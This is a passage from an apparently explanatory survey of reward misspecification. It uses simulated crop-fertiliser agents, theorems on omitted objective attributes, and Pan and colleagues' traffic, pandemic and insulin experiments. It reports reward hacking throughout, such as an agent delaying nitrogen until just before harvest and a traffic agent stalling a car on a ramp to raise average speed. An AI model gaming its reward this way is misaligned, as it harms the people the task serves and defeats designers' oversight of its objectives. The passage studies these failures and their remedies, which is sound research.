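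| Agent or schedule | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Efficiency | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price (β about 1.1) | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 0.61 | 46 |
| β = 10 | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 0.79 | 48 |
| Charge for leaching | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 1.07 | 35 |
| Reward for efficiency | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 0.87 | 43 |
| Fixed schedule | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 0.78 | 45 |
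| Planner that knows the weather | 202 | 9.73 | 40 | 0.83 | 38 |

Surplus is the nitrogen that enters the field (in fertiliser, seed and deposits from the air) minus the nitrogen in the harvested grain. Efficiency is the grain's nitrogen divided by the nitrogen that enters. The last column shows the nitrogen lost through leaching and as gas.

As written, the rewards behind the top two rows differ only in β. Raising it from 1.1 to 10 cut the nitrogen dose by 80 kg and the harvest by 320 kg, or about 4 kg of wheat for each kilogram of nitrogen saved. This fits the theory, since a kilogram of nitrogen that adds 4 kg of wheat is worth spreading when the penalty is 1.1 but not when it is 10.

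However, the higher price did not measurably reduce nitrogen losses. The surplus fell by 70 kg, but Baja and colleagues explain that the crop stores part of any extra nitrogen in its leaves and stems, where it counts as surplus but not as loss. The simulated season ends at harvest, so the table does not show what happens to the nitrogen in the straw afterwards.

### Charging for the loss itself

A flat price per kilogram of nitrogen reflects the damage poorly because the damage varies so much. When Baja and colleagues moved their efficiency-trained agent to other soils, it still used a median of 190 kg of nitrogen, but the field lost 0.4 kg on clay and 96 kg on sand. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) notes a further complication, which is that nitrous oxide emissions rise non-linearly with excess fertiliser.

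A charge for the nitrogen lost would reflect these differences, provided that the simulator models them. The crop model in CropGym treated a fixed share of each dose as lost, whatever the timing or weather, so a charge for losses in that model would be another flat price on fertiliser.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, used the more detailed DSSAT model for maize in Iowa and Florida, without irrigation. Their reward charges for leaching and also penalises large totals:

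reward = 0.1 × plant weight − 0.1 × nitrogen − 0.1 × leached nitrate − penalty

The reward counts plant weight only at harvest and includes everything above ground. A kilogram of leached nitrate lowers the reward by as much as a kilogram of plant raises it, which is a very small penalty. In Iowa, the trained deep Q-network applied 240 kg of nitrogen and 0.12 kg leached, so leaching lowered its reward by about 0.01 points out of 2,147.

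The Florida agent applied 80 kg in one dose and leached 33 kg. A standard schedule with the same dose, applied when the maize had five leaves, leached 65 kg. The agent scored 167 points higher, but only about 3 of those points came from lower leaching and the rest from a heavier crop. Presumably the larger crop led the agent to a better day to fertilise, and the reduced leaching was a side effect. Wu and colleagues did not train an agent without the leaching charge, so the effect of the charge is unknown.

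Each time the agent fertilises, it loses one point for every kilogram by which the season's total so far exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 200 kg and the agent has already applied that much, four more doses of 40 kg would lose it 40 + 80 + 120 + 160 = 400 points, equal to the reward for 4 tonnes of plant. A single extra dose of 160 kg would lose it only 160 points. The penalty therefore favours large doses over small ones, although Baja and colleagues point out that small, frequent doses are best for uptake.

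The published scores that can be checked against the formula contain no penalty, so the policies that earned them stayed within the threshold. The penalty may have mattered more in the first 200 training seasons, when the agent acted mostly at random, over-fertilised and lost many points.

A charge can also be too high. In the invented field, where an extra kilogram of nitrogen adds 50 − 0.2N kg of maize at a dose of N kg, charging the agent 30 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen lowers the best dose to 100 kg. At a charge of 50 kg, the agent does best by spreading none, and the yield falls to 4,000 kg.

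Damage to the soil is harder to notice. The leaching-charge agent of Baja and colleagues used the weights from Tao and colleagues, under which the penalty for leaching a kilogram of nitrate equals the reward for 25 kg of grain. It had the lowest losses in the table and still harvested 9 tonnes, but the grain removed 11 kg more nitrogen than had entered the field. Agronomists call this soil mining. It uses up reserves that later crops will need, and the agent receives no penalty for it.

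### Caps and shadow prices

The alternative to a price is a limit. A constrained decision problem asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected use of an input stays within a limit d. One way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price with a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = return − λ × (use − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. For any fixed λ, the term λ × d is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one an agent would learn if λ were subtracted from its reward for each unit of the input it used. Training adjusts λ along with the policy, raising it while use is above the limit and lowering it while use is below. If the process settles, either use is exactly at the limit or λ is zero because the agent stays within the limit without a penalty.

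Take the invented field with a cap of 200 kg and nitrogen otherwise free, and measure the return in kilograms of maize:

L = 4000 + 50N − 0.1N² − λ × (N − 200)

For a given λ, the best dose N satisfies 50 − 0.2N = λ, so N = 250 − 5λ. λ starts at zero and rises each round by a tenth of the amount by which the dose exceeds 200 kg. The agent first picks 250 kg, which is 50 kg too much, so λ becomes 5. It then picks 225 kg, λ rises to 7.5, and the next dose is 212.5 kg. The doses approach 200 kg and λ approaches 10.

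So the multiplier settles at the cap's shadow price, the $1.58 given earlier, here measured in maize. This is roughly the maize the farmer loses to the cap at the margin, since raising the limit to 201 kg would add 9.9 kg of maize. If the agent already pays the market price of 5 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen, the shadow price is only the remaining 5 kg. With the market price and a cap of 240 kg, the shadow price is zero, because the agent would apply only 225 kg.

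A price of 10 and a cap of 200 kg give the same dose in this field, but they can give different doses when conditions change. Suppose that in a dry year the first kilogram of nitrogen adds 30 kg of maize instead of 50. At a price of 10, the best dose drops to 100 kg, whereas an agent with free nitrogen and a cap would spread 150. In a very good year, when the first kilogram adds 70 kg, the best dose at that price is 300 kg, while the cap still limits the agent to 200. A price is better suited to damage that grows steadily with each kilogram, and a cap to damage that becomes severe beyond some point.

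A price has an advantage in dry years only if the agent can detect that the year is dry. In two of Kallenberg and colleagues' 16 test years, so little rain fell that the best dose at a β of 10 was zero. The trained agent, which received only past weather data, fertilised anyway and got a negative score. Kallenberg and colleagues suggest a hard limit on total nitrogen as an alternative, but any limit that allowed a normal dose in other years would have allowed the same mistake.

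Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, combined prices with limits in a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Each week a language model proposes limits on fertiliser and irrigation for a simulated maize field in South Asia, and a search program looks for the most profitable plan within them. Nitrogen costs $0.65 per kilogram, and the system charges another $1.24 for each kilogram that leaches and $0.75 for each millimetre of water that drains below the roots. Over 11 seasons in an irrigated region, its plans yielded 15% more maize and leached 53% less nitrate than the region's standard schedule.

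Without the limits, the program greatly overused nitrogen and water even though the prices were the same. In the first week of the 2019 season, it chose 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about 6,000 mm of water. The nitrogen alone cost more than $3,900, and the season ended with a loss of $2,887. A missing price can't explain this overuse, but a weak search probably can. The program tests only about 90 plans in the first week of a 17-week season, and with no upper limit on the doses it probably never found a good one. A cap can therefore help even when every price is right, because it prevents a weak optimiser from choosing absurd doses.

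A cap on the amount does not control the timing, though. When Charan and colleagues replaced the weekly limits with fixed ones based on regional practice, the program put 190 kg on the field at planting in 2019, long before the young crop could take it up. Averaged over the 11 seasons, environmental charges rose by 20%, or $54 per hectare. Profit after those charges still rose by $175, so the program was doing what it was rewarded for. Either the price of leaching was too low, or the objection to such plans concerns factors the reward omitted, such as whether a farmer can carry them out.

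### Rewarding efficiency

The European Union's Nitrogen Expert Panel judges farms partly by the efficiency ratio in the table. An agent rewarded for this ratio alone would apply as little nitrogen as it could, because shrinking the denominator raises the ratio. The invented field yields 50 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen at a dose of 200 kg, 80 kg at 100 kg and 449 kg at 10 kg. The panel therefore sets an upper limit as well as a lower one, treating efficiency below 0.5 as waste and efficiency above 0.9 as a risk of soil mining.

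Baja and colleagues built both limits into a reward that the agent receives once, at harvest:

reward = E × S + Y

E is 1 when efficiency is between 0.5 and 0.9, and S is 1 when the surplus is between 0 and 40 kg. Outside those ranges, each falls gradually to zero. Y is the harvest, scaled so that a very good harvest is about 1. Y counts only when E and S are both 1.

This reward does not price nitrogen, but it works much like a 40 kg cap on the surplus. A good harvest with a surplus of 39 kg scores about 2, and the same harvest with 41 kg scores about 1. Below 40 kg, the agent gains from any nitrogen that increases the harvest. The planner that knows the weather therefore kept its median surplus at 39.9 kg on every soil tested.

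The trained agent has no information about future weather and stayed further from the limit, with a median surplus of 27 kg. That is close to the opposite limit, an efficiency of 0.9, which a field that takes in 210 kg of nitrogen reaches at a surplus of 21 kg. In 10 of the 39 test years, the agent was in the soil-mining range. Compared with the fixed schedule, it used 30 kg less nitrogen, harvested about 150 kg less wheat and roughly halved the surplus. Losses to water and air also looked slightly lower, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

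Early versions of the agent held back nitrogen for most of the season and then fertilised shortly before harvest, which Baja and colleagues describe as reward hacking. To prevent this, they allowed at most four applications a season, all between the crop's emergence and its flowering, and trained the agent with a Lagrangian penalty. Each violation lowers the agent's reward by λ, and the permitted number of violations is zero. Since the number of violations can't be negative, λ can never fall, and it rises until the violations stop. In the season that Baja and colleagues plotted, the agent followed both rules.

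The same method failed when Baja and colleagues used it to hold the other agents to the efficiency and surplus ranges. The market-price agent was supposed to keep its surplus below 40 kg but ended with a median of 120 kg. The researchers blame the network that predicts future violations, which could not forecast either quantity well. The published formula may point to another cause, because it assigns the cost to seasons inside the target range instead of outside it. This could be a misprint, but if the code did the same, training discouraged the agents from staying within the target range.

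### Free measurements and a full quota

The rewards so far treat information about the field as free, although soil tests and field trips cost a farmer money. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, added these costs for simulated Dutch wheat:

reward = grain growth − 2 × nitrogen − 10 per fertilising trip − cost of measurements

The reward is measured in kilograms of wheat. Each week the agent chooses a nitrogen dose and decides which of five facts about the crop and soil to measure. It can also accept a deduction from its reward to see a sixth number, which is random and therefore useless. Total nitrogen can't exceed 200 kg per hectare, to reflect Dutch rules.

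| Cost per measurement (kg of wheat) | Looks at the random number per year | Looks at leaf area per year | Median yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 23.9 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7.59 |
| 5 to 25, by type | 0.2 | 5.5 | 7.46 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

When measurements carried no penalty, the agents looked at the random number in half of the 47 weeks, as they would have by flipping a coin. This is a pure case of indifferent overuse. A penalty of 10 kg of wheat, little more than a thousandth of the harvest, nearly eliminated it.

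The charge also discouraged useful measurements, and yields fell as the charge for measuring rose. At a charge of 60 kg, agents measured almost nothing and some seasons failed almost completely. The fixed charge for each trip also gives the agent a reason to apply fewer, larger doses, because the trip charges for spreading 60 kg of nitrogen come to 10 kg of wheat if it is spread all at once and 60 kg if it is split into six small doses.

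Every trained agent used the full 200 kg of nitrogen, whatever the price of measurements. The cap therefore set the dose, and the price of 2 kg of wheat had no effect on it. The same happens in the invented field, where the dose stays at the 200 kg cap for any price from 0 to 10.

The same total amount of nitrogen produced very different harvests and amounts of waste depending on how it was applied. Three fixed doses adding up to 200 kg gave a median yield of 7.3 tonnes. The same total spread at random over the season gave 0.65 tonnes, so most of that nitrogen must not have ended up in the grain.

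### Penalising stress in cotton

Xu and He (2025), in *NDRL*, object to penalising inputs directly, because such a penalty ignores whether the crop needs them. They trained two agents to water and fertilise simulated cotton in Xinjiang, China, on 12 fixed dates. One agent picks rough amounts and the other refines them. The second agent's reward is the yield plus or minus a fixed amount, depending on plant stress, which is the simulator's measure of whether the crop lacks water or nitrogen. The agent loses points for an above-average dose when the plants lack neither, and gains points for one when they lack both.

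When the plants lack only nitrogen or only water, the bonus and the penalty in the published formula both apply and cancel out. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for giving a large nitrogen dose to plants that are short of nitrogen but not of water, apart from any gain in yield.

A bigger problem is that the penalty is the same for any dose above the average, so once the agent exceeds the average, it can add more nitrogen without further penalty. The stress signal doesn't discourage this, because it is zero whether the field holds a little too much nitrogen or a great deal.

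Xu and He limit the total separately. The first agent receives a penalty of 5,370 points once the season's nitrogen reaches 250 kg or its water reaches 537 mm, the amounts used in a real field trial. The second agent, which sets the final doses, has no such penalty in its reward. In 2023, the two agents used 248 kg of nitrogen and produced 6,641 kg of cotton, compared with 6,110 kg in the trial. In 2024, they used 264 kg of nitrogen, 14 kg over the limit, and produced 7,913 kg of cotton, compared with 7,414 kg in the trial. Water use was 7% to 9% lower than in the trial.

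Xu and He measure nitrogen efficiency as cotton per kilogram of nitrogen. In 2024 that ratio rose slightly, from 29.65 to 29.97, even though more nitrogen went onto the field.

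## A theorem on quantities the objective leaves out

The crop rewards left out one or two known costs, which a designer could add from a price list. In many other tasks, designers can't list everything they care about. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

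In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived conditions under which leaving a quantity out of the objective is certain to cause harm, and under which that harm has no limit.

### A shared budget and a short list

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something a person values, so more of it is always better. The attributes all draw on a shared resource, and once it runs out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum. The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the agent changes the world step by step towards the highest proxy score.

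The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D):

utility = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The limit of 100 stands for the users' finite attention and the space on the screen. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 4 to 5 uses 9 units, and going from 9 to 10 uses 19. Take zero as the minimum of every attribute. (Below zero, the squares would no longer work as a budget, because lowering an attribute would use up resources instead of freeing them.)

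The best the site can do is 5 for each attribute, a utility of 20. Suppose it starts with a simple chronological ranking that is good for diversity and well-being, at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), with a utility of 17.6. The designers then reward the agent for A + B, which are easier to measure. If the agent raises both equally, the site goes through these states:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
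|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is good until the second row. By the last row, the site is worse than before anyone optimised it. The final step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but removes the remaining diversity and well-being. Rewarding a different pair of attributes wouldn't help, since every pair leads to a final utility of 14.1.

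Theorem 1 covers the last row. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. For the proof, suppose the agent has settled on a state in which diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free a little of the budget, which the agent could use to raise ad revenue slightly. That state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the agent had not settled. The argument works for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes.

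Theorem 1 does not imply harm. Suppose utility is A + B and the budget is A + B ≤ 10, so the two attributes trade one for one. An agent rewarded for A alone moves all ten units into A, and utility is still 10.

### How far utility can fall

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Here that means no attribute can grow or shrink forever within the set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, an agent that fully optimises any incomplete proxy ends up below u, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee.

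The proof builds on the earlier one. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. If an unmentioned attribute can still fall in that state, the agent can trade it for more of a mentioned one and raise the proxy score. The states with the highest proxy scores therefore all have utility below u.

A hypothetical world with two attributes, x and y, shows the effect of the minimum. Both attributes can be negative, utility is x + y, and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 2. Utility is highest when both are zero, but the proxy depends only on x.

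| Minimum of y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| −3 | 0.91 | −2.09 |
| −10 | 0.999 | −9.00 |

However far y falls, x never reaches 1. The agent gives up more and more y for smaller and smaller gains in x, and stops only when y reaches its minimum. The website can't end below 14.1 because its attributes can't fall below zero. An outcome can therefore be "arbitrarily bad" only if something people value can fall a very long way, and whether that is true of a real task is an empirical question.

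Both the theorem and Russell's remark also concern agents that gain from ever more of something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, objects that the other variables need not go to extremes if the target is an ordinary value. The invented maize field supports this. If the reward were −(yield − 10,000)², the agent would spread exactly 200 kg of nitrogen even if nitrogen were free, because any other dose misses the target. But the reply goes on to undermine its own objection. When yields vary with the weather, the expected penalty is

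(average yield − 10,000)² + variance of the yield

Once the average harvest is right, the agent can still gain by making the harvest steadier, and it will use any amount of an input that the reward doesn't penalize to achieve this. A perfectly steady harvest is an extreme value because its variation is zero.

### Teachers, builders and unmeasured work

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Attention corresponds to the shared budget, and the pay formula to the proxy.

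One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work is finished on time but can't measure care and good advice, and without care the job is worthless. They assume that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it as the owner wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed earn more than an hour spent on care, so the builder attends only to speed and the job is worth nothing. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner can measure speed.

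The same reasoning may explain some real contracts. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchisee has a stake in that value as well as in sales.

A fixed fee has no useful equivalent in reinforcement learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, when paid a fixed fee, is indifferent between many ways of dividing the day and follows the employer's preference among them. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such preference to follow when several policies earn the same reward. Their other advice, for an employer who can't measure an important task, applies better to reinforcement learning. Restricting the competing activities can replace paying for the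 task, just as a cap on nitrogen can replace a price.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems but assume that the evaluation drives only part of the agent's behaviour, while the designer's real aims drive the rest. In the website example, if the split is half and half, the agent gives A and B full weight but C and D half weight, and settles at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2). Utility is 19.0, much closer to 20 than to 14.1, so even half weight on the missing attributes prevents most of the loss.

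Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools, but this does not follow from their model. Their counting is plausible. Besides the single tools, 10 tools form 45 pairs that could go wrong, and 100 tools form 4,950, far more than anyone is likely to check. But if all qualities matter equally and the split is again half and half, evaluating half of them loses 5% of the achievable utility in the website's type of budget. Evaluating one in a hundred loses only 0.5%, because nearly all the qualities then have the same weight and the agent treats them alike.

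### Why a proxy helps before it harms

The website improved before it got worse, and Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for this pattern. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. All the possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in many dimensions. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so a reward function gives a direction in this space along which the return rises at a constant rate.

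In a two-dimensional example, a crop is short of nitrogen on half of the days and well supplied on the other half, and the weather alone determines which. A policy is a point in a square whose coordinates are how often the agent fertilises on deficient days and how often it does so on well-supplied days. Fertilising on all the deficient days adds maize worth 5 points, and fertilising on all the well-supplied days adds maize worth 1 point. The true reward subtracts 2 points for the nitrogen in each case, which leaves 3 points for the deficient days and −1 for the well-supplied days. A proxy that omits this deduction gives 5 and 1.

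| Stage of training | Fertilises on short days | Fertilises on well-supplied days | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (random) | 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| First edge | 100% | 60% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Training starts in the middle of the square and follows the direction of the proxy, which is about 30 degrees from the direction of the true reward. Because the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving through the interior raises both. The agent reaches the edge when it fertilises on 100% of the short days. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving along the edge, using more fertiliser on days when the crop hardly needs it, which lowers the true reward.

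In a larger problem, training hits one face after another and changes direction each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gains less per unit of distance after each turn, and that a slower gain makes a loss of true reward more likely. They derive a stopping rule from this. The designer estimates the largest angle θ that could separate the proxy from the true reward, and ends training when

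proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain per unit in the open interior

In the example, the gain in the interior is 5.1 per unit and sin θ is about 0.5, so the threshold is about 2.5. Along the edge the proxy gains only 1 per unit, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 2.4. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would keep training going exactly when it should stop.)

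The rule is cautious because it has to work for every possible true reward within the angle θ. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, it prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of task. It also can't find the best policy in the table, because training never passes through that policy's corner. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the designer's estimate.

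Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone could supply the estimate for a general-purpose AI system. They draw on newer results about selecting for very high proxy scores. If extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme true values, more optimisation keeps helping. If they are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and further optimisation can make things worse. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. They still want developers to stop early and leave a safety margin, but their argument gives no way to choose the size of that margin. The problem is easier on a farm, where a designer who knows the price of nitrogen to within a range can calculate the largest angle. However, the designer could just as well put a price from that range into the reward.

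### Overuse without a trade

An input such as nitrogen fits the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell if we take the attributes to be the harvest and the money not spent on fertiliser. A reward that treats nitrogen as free includes only the harvest. When overuse still adds maize, as in going from 225 to 250 kg in the invented field, the farmer gives up money for that maize. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on this kind of trade.

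The proof doesn't apply beyond 250 kg. It requires that every cut in an attribute the objective omits allow an increase in one it includes, but at the yield ceiling, spending more doesn't produce more maize. The theorem doesn't rule out overuse by an agent indifferent to the extra input, but it gives no reason to expect this overuse or way to estimate its size.

The geometry explains the overuse slightly better. If fertilising on well-supplied days adds no maize in the small example, the proxy gives 5 points for the short days and nothing for the others, so training moves straight to the edge and stops. The agent still fertilises on half of the well-supplied days because it started out doing so. Its true reward rises throughout training, from 0.5 to 2, although 3 was possible. Because the true reward never falls, a search for Goodhart's law would not detect the problem. Real training methods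 don't follow the steepest path exactly, and the one used for the maize agents has its own sources of drift. Even so, this picture agrees with the free-nitrogen totals in Florida, which averaged close to what random doses would give.

For the same reason, a result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does not apply to the simulated farm. The result concerns agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe and a suitable limit on capability leads to valuable outcomes. On the farm, random doses are already ruinous, since an agent needs no skill to waste a free input. The paper's model does allow policies to tie for best, but it breaks ties using an order of outcomes fixed in advance.

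Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a case between a fair trade and pure waste, in which a robot raises an attribute the objective mentions by a tiny amount, say 0.01, while lowering an unmentioned one by a huge amount, say 100. The free-nitrogen policy in Florida came close to this, earning about $15 more reward by using nitrogen that would really cost over $15,000. If the designer has to prepare for such a robot, the only plan that never loses utility is to switch it off at once.

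To get a more useful result, the paper assumes an "efficient robot", one that doesn't destroy resources. It never chooses a state if another possible state has at least as high a proxy score, changes no attribute more, and changes at least one attribute less. An efficient robot wouldn't choose a dose of 1,000 kg, because 250 kg gives the same harvest and leaves the farmer's money closer to where it started. The assumption excludes indifferent overuse by definition.

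### Two remedies and their assumptions

The paper's first remedy is to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided that the proxy weights the mentioned attributes correctly. On the website, this would prevent all harm but also any improvement. At the starting point, diversity and well-being use 92 of the 100 units of the budget, and the best use of the remaining 8 is to keep A and B at 2 each. If the site started at (2, 2, 5, 5) instead, 42 units would be free, and the agent could raise utility from 14 to 20 without touching C or D. So the remedy lets an agent use idle resources but not shift those already in use. On the farm, a strict version would forbid buying any fertiliser.

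It also assumes that the agent can tell which attributes to leave alone. But the designer left them out of the proxy because nobody could list them all. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalising changes to the world in general.

The second remedy is to update the proxy regularly, using what the paper calls each attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the utility gained per unit of the shared budget. On the website, the sensitivity of A is 1 ÷ (2 × A). At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for A and B but only 0.07 for C and D, so the designer should reward A + B at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1 and the designer should stop the agent, at a utility of 20. The paper proves that an efficient robot increases utility at every step if the designer always rewards the J most sensitive attributes. The guarantee ends when the top J + 1 attributes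 are equally sensitive, which can happen before the best state is reached.

Combining the two remedies removes that limit. The designer rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes and keeps the rest fixed. On the website, the agent might first trade diversity against ad revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 17.6 to 18.8. It might then do the same with well-being and engagement, which raises utility to 20. The paper proves that this procedure always approaches the best possible state.

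Updating the objective requires a designer who can see the whole state and knows which attributes matter most at that moment. The agent must also change the world slowly enough between updates, and it must not interfere with them. These conditions are much easier to meet in a crop simulator than in the real world, because the designer can check the nitrogen total after each round of training, add a price for nitrogen to the reward, and train again. On a real field, the agent would already have applied 43 tonnes of urea per hectare in the first season, before the designer made that correction.

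## Insulin, lockdowns and traffic: omitted costs and more capable agents

The theorem on omitted attributes concerns an agent that optimises its proxy completely. Real agents fall short of that to varying degrees, so a more capable agent might do more damage with the same faulty reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulators (road traffic, a pandemic, a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid). To vary the agents' ability, they changed the size of the agent's neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward.

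### Less risk, more insulin

In the diabetes simulator, the agent sees the patient's recent blood glucose and insulin doses and repeatedly chooses the next dose. Pan and colleagues used a proxy reward that counts the patient's health risk but ignores the true objective, the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, their treatment cost more in total.

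Extra insulin saves money only if it prevents enough emergencies:

1,350 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 4,200 units per visit avoided

Suppose an agent raises a patient's insulin dose from 40 to 50 units a day. The extra 10 units cost $3.20 a day, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one emergency visit about every 14 months.

Whether the larger networks were hacking the reward depends on who is paying. Cost might be the true objective for an insurer or a clinic with a fixed budget, but a patient would probably be glad to pay $3.20 a day for the lower risk. The calculation also includes no benefit from good health beyond the emergency visits it prevents.

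The agent is rewarded for this overuse, since the extra insulin improves its risk score. But too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low, which raises the risk again, so the agent has a reason to stop even if the reward function doesn't penalize insulin use directly. The maize simulator had no such natural limit on unpenalized nitrogen.

### The lockdown and the blocked ramp

In the pandemic simulator, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions. The proxy reward omits the political cost of lockdowns. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the proxy's weights as 10 for infections, 0.1 for keeping restrictions low and 0.01 for changing them smoothly. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. The terms may have different scales, but the omitted one is clearly important. An agent trained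 on the proxy keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025).

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed. Suppose there are 16 cars on the highway and 4 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone slows to 15 metres per second, so the average is 15. If the first car on the ramp stops for good, the highway cars can travel at 25 while the four ramp cars stand still, and the average rises to 20. A capable agent learns to stop its car on the ramp. The people behind it never get to work, but the proxy counts them only as zeros in the average speed, however long they wait.

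With both of these proxies, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once networks reached a certain size, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. The reason may be that merging and blocking the ramp are separate strategies, and a car that only hesitates gets little of the benefit of either. A small network that can only learn to merge looks well behaved. Once a network is large enough to learn to block, training favours blocking, and the smaller agents' results would have given no warning of the change. The insulin case had no such jump, perhaps because a dose can rise one unit at a time.

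Wasting unpriced nitrogen took no skill. When extra use of an input increases the reward, however, the agent has to discover that it does, so greater ability should make the overuse worse.

### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three kinds. A proxy with a wrong weight includes the right terms but counts one of them too much or too little. A proxy with a wrong concept uses a different idea of what the designer wants, such as speed instead of commuting time, and one with a wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period.

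| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward in more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charge for acceleration too low | Weight | No harm |
| Traffic | Charge for lane changes too low | Weight | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Fell suddenly |
| Pandemic | Charge for illness too low | Weight | No harm |
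| Pandemic | Political cost missing | Concept | Fell suddenly |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Fell, without a jump |
| Riverraid | Charge for movement too low | Weight | No harm |
| Riverraid | Needless charge for shooting | Concept | No harm |

Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost as a wrong concept, though it could also be seen as a wrong weight of zero. A reward can also leave out an input because its scope is wrong, as with the nitrogen still in the soil at Zaragoza when the maize agent's episode ended.

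Only one of the four proxies with a wrong weight did harm, compared with four of the other five. That fits the idea that a penalty that is too small is much less dangerous than no penalty. But nine cases are few, and Pan and colleagues chose how far to lower each weight, so a larger cut might have changed the result.

### Four faulty proxies that did no harm

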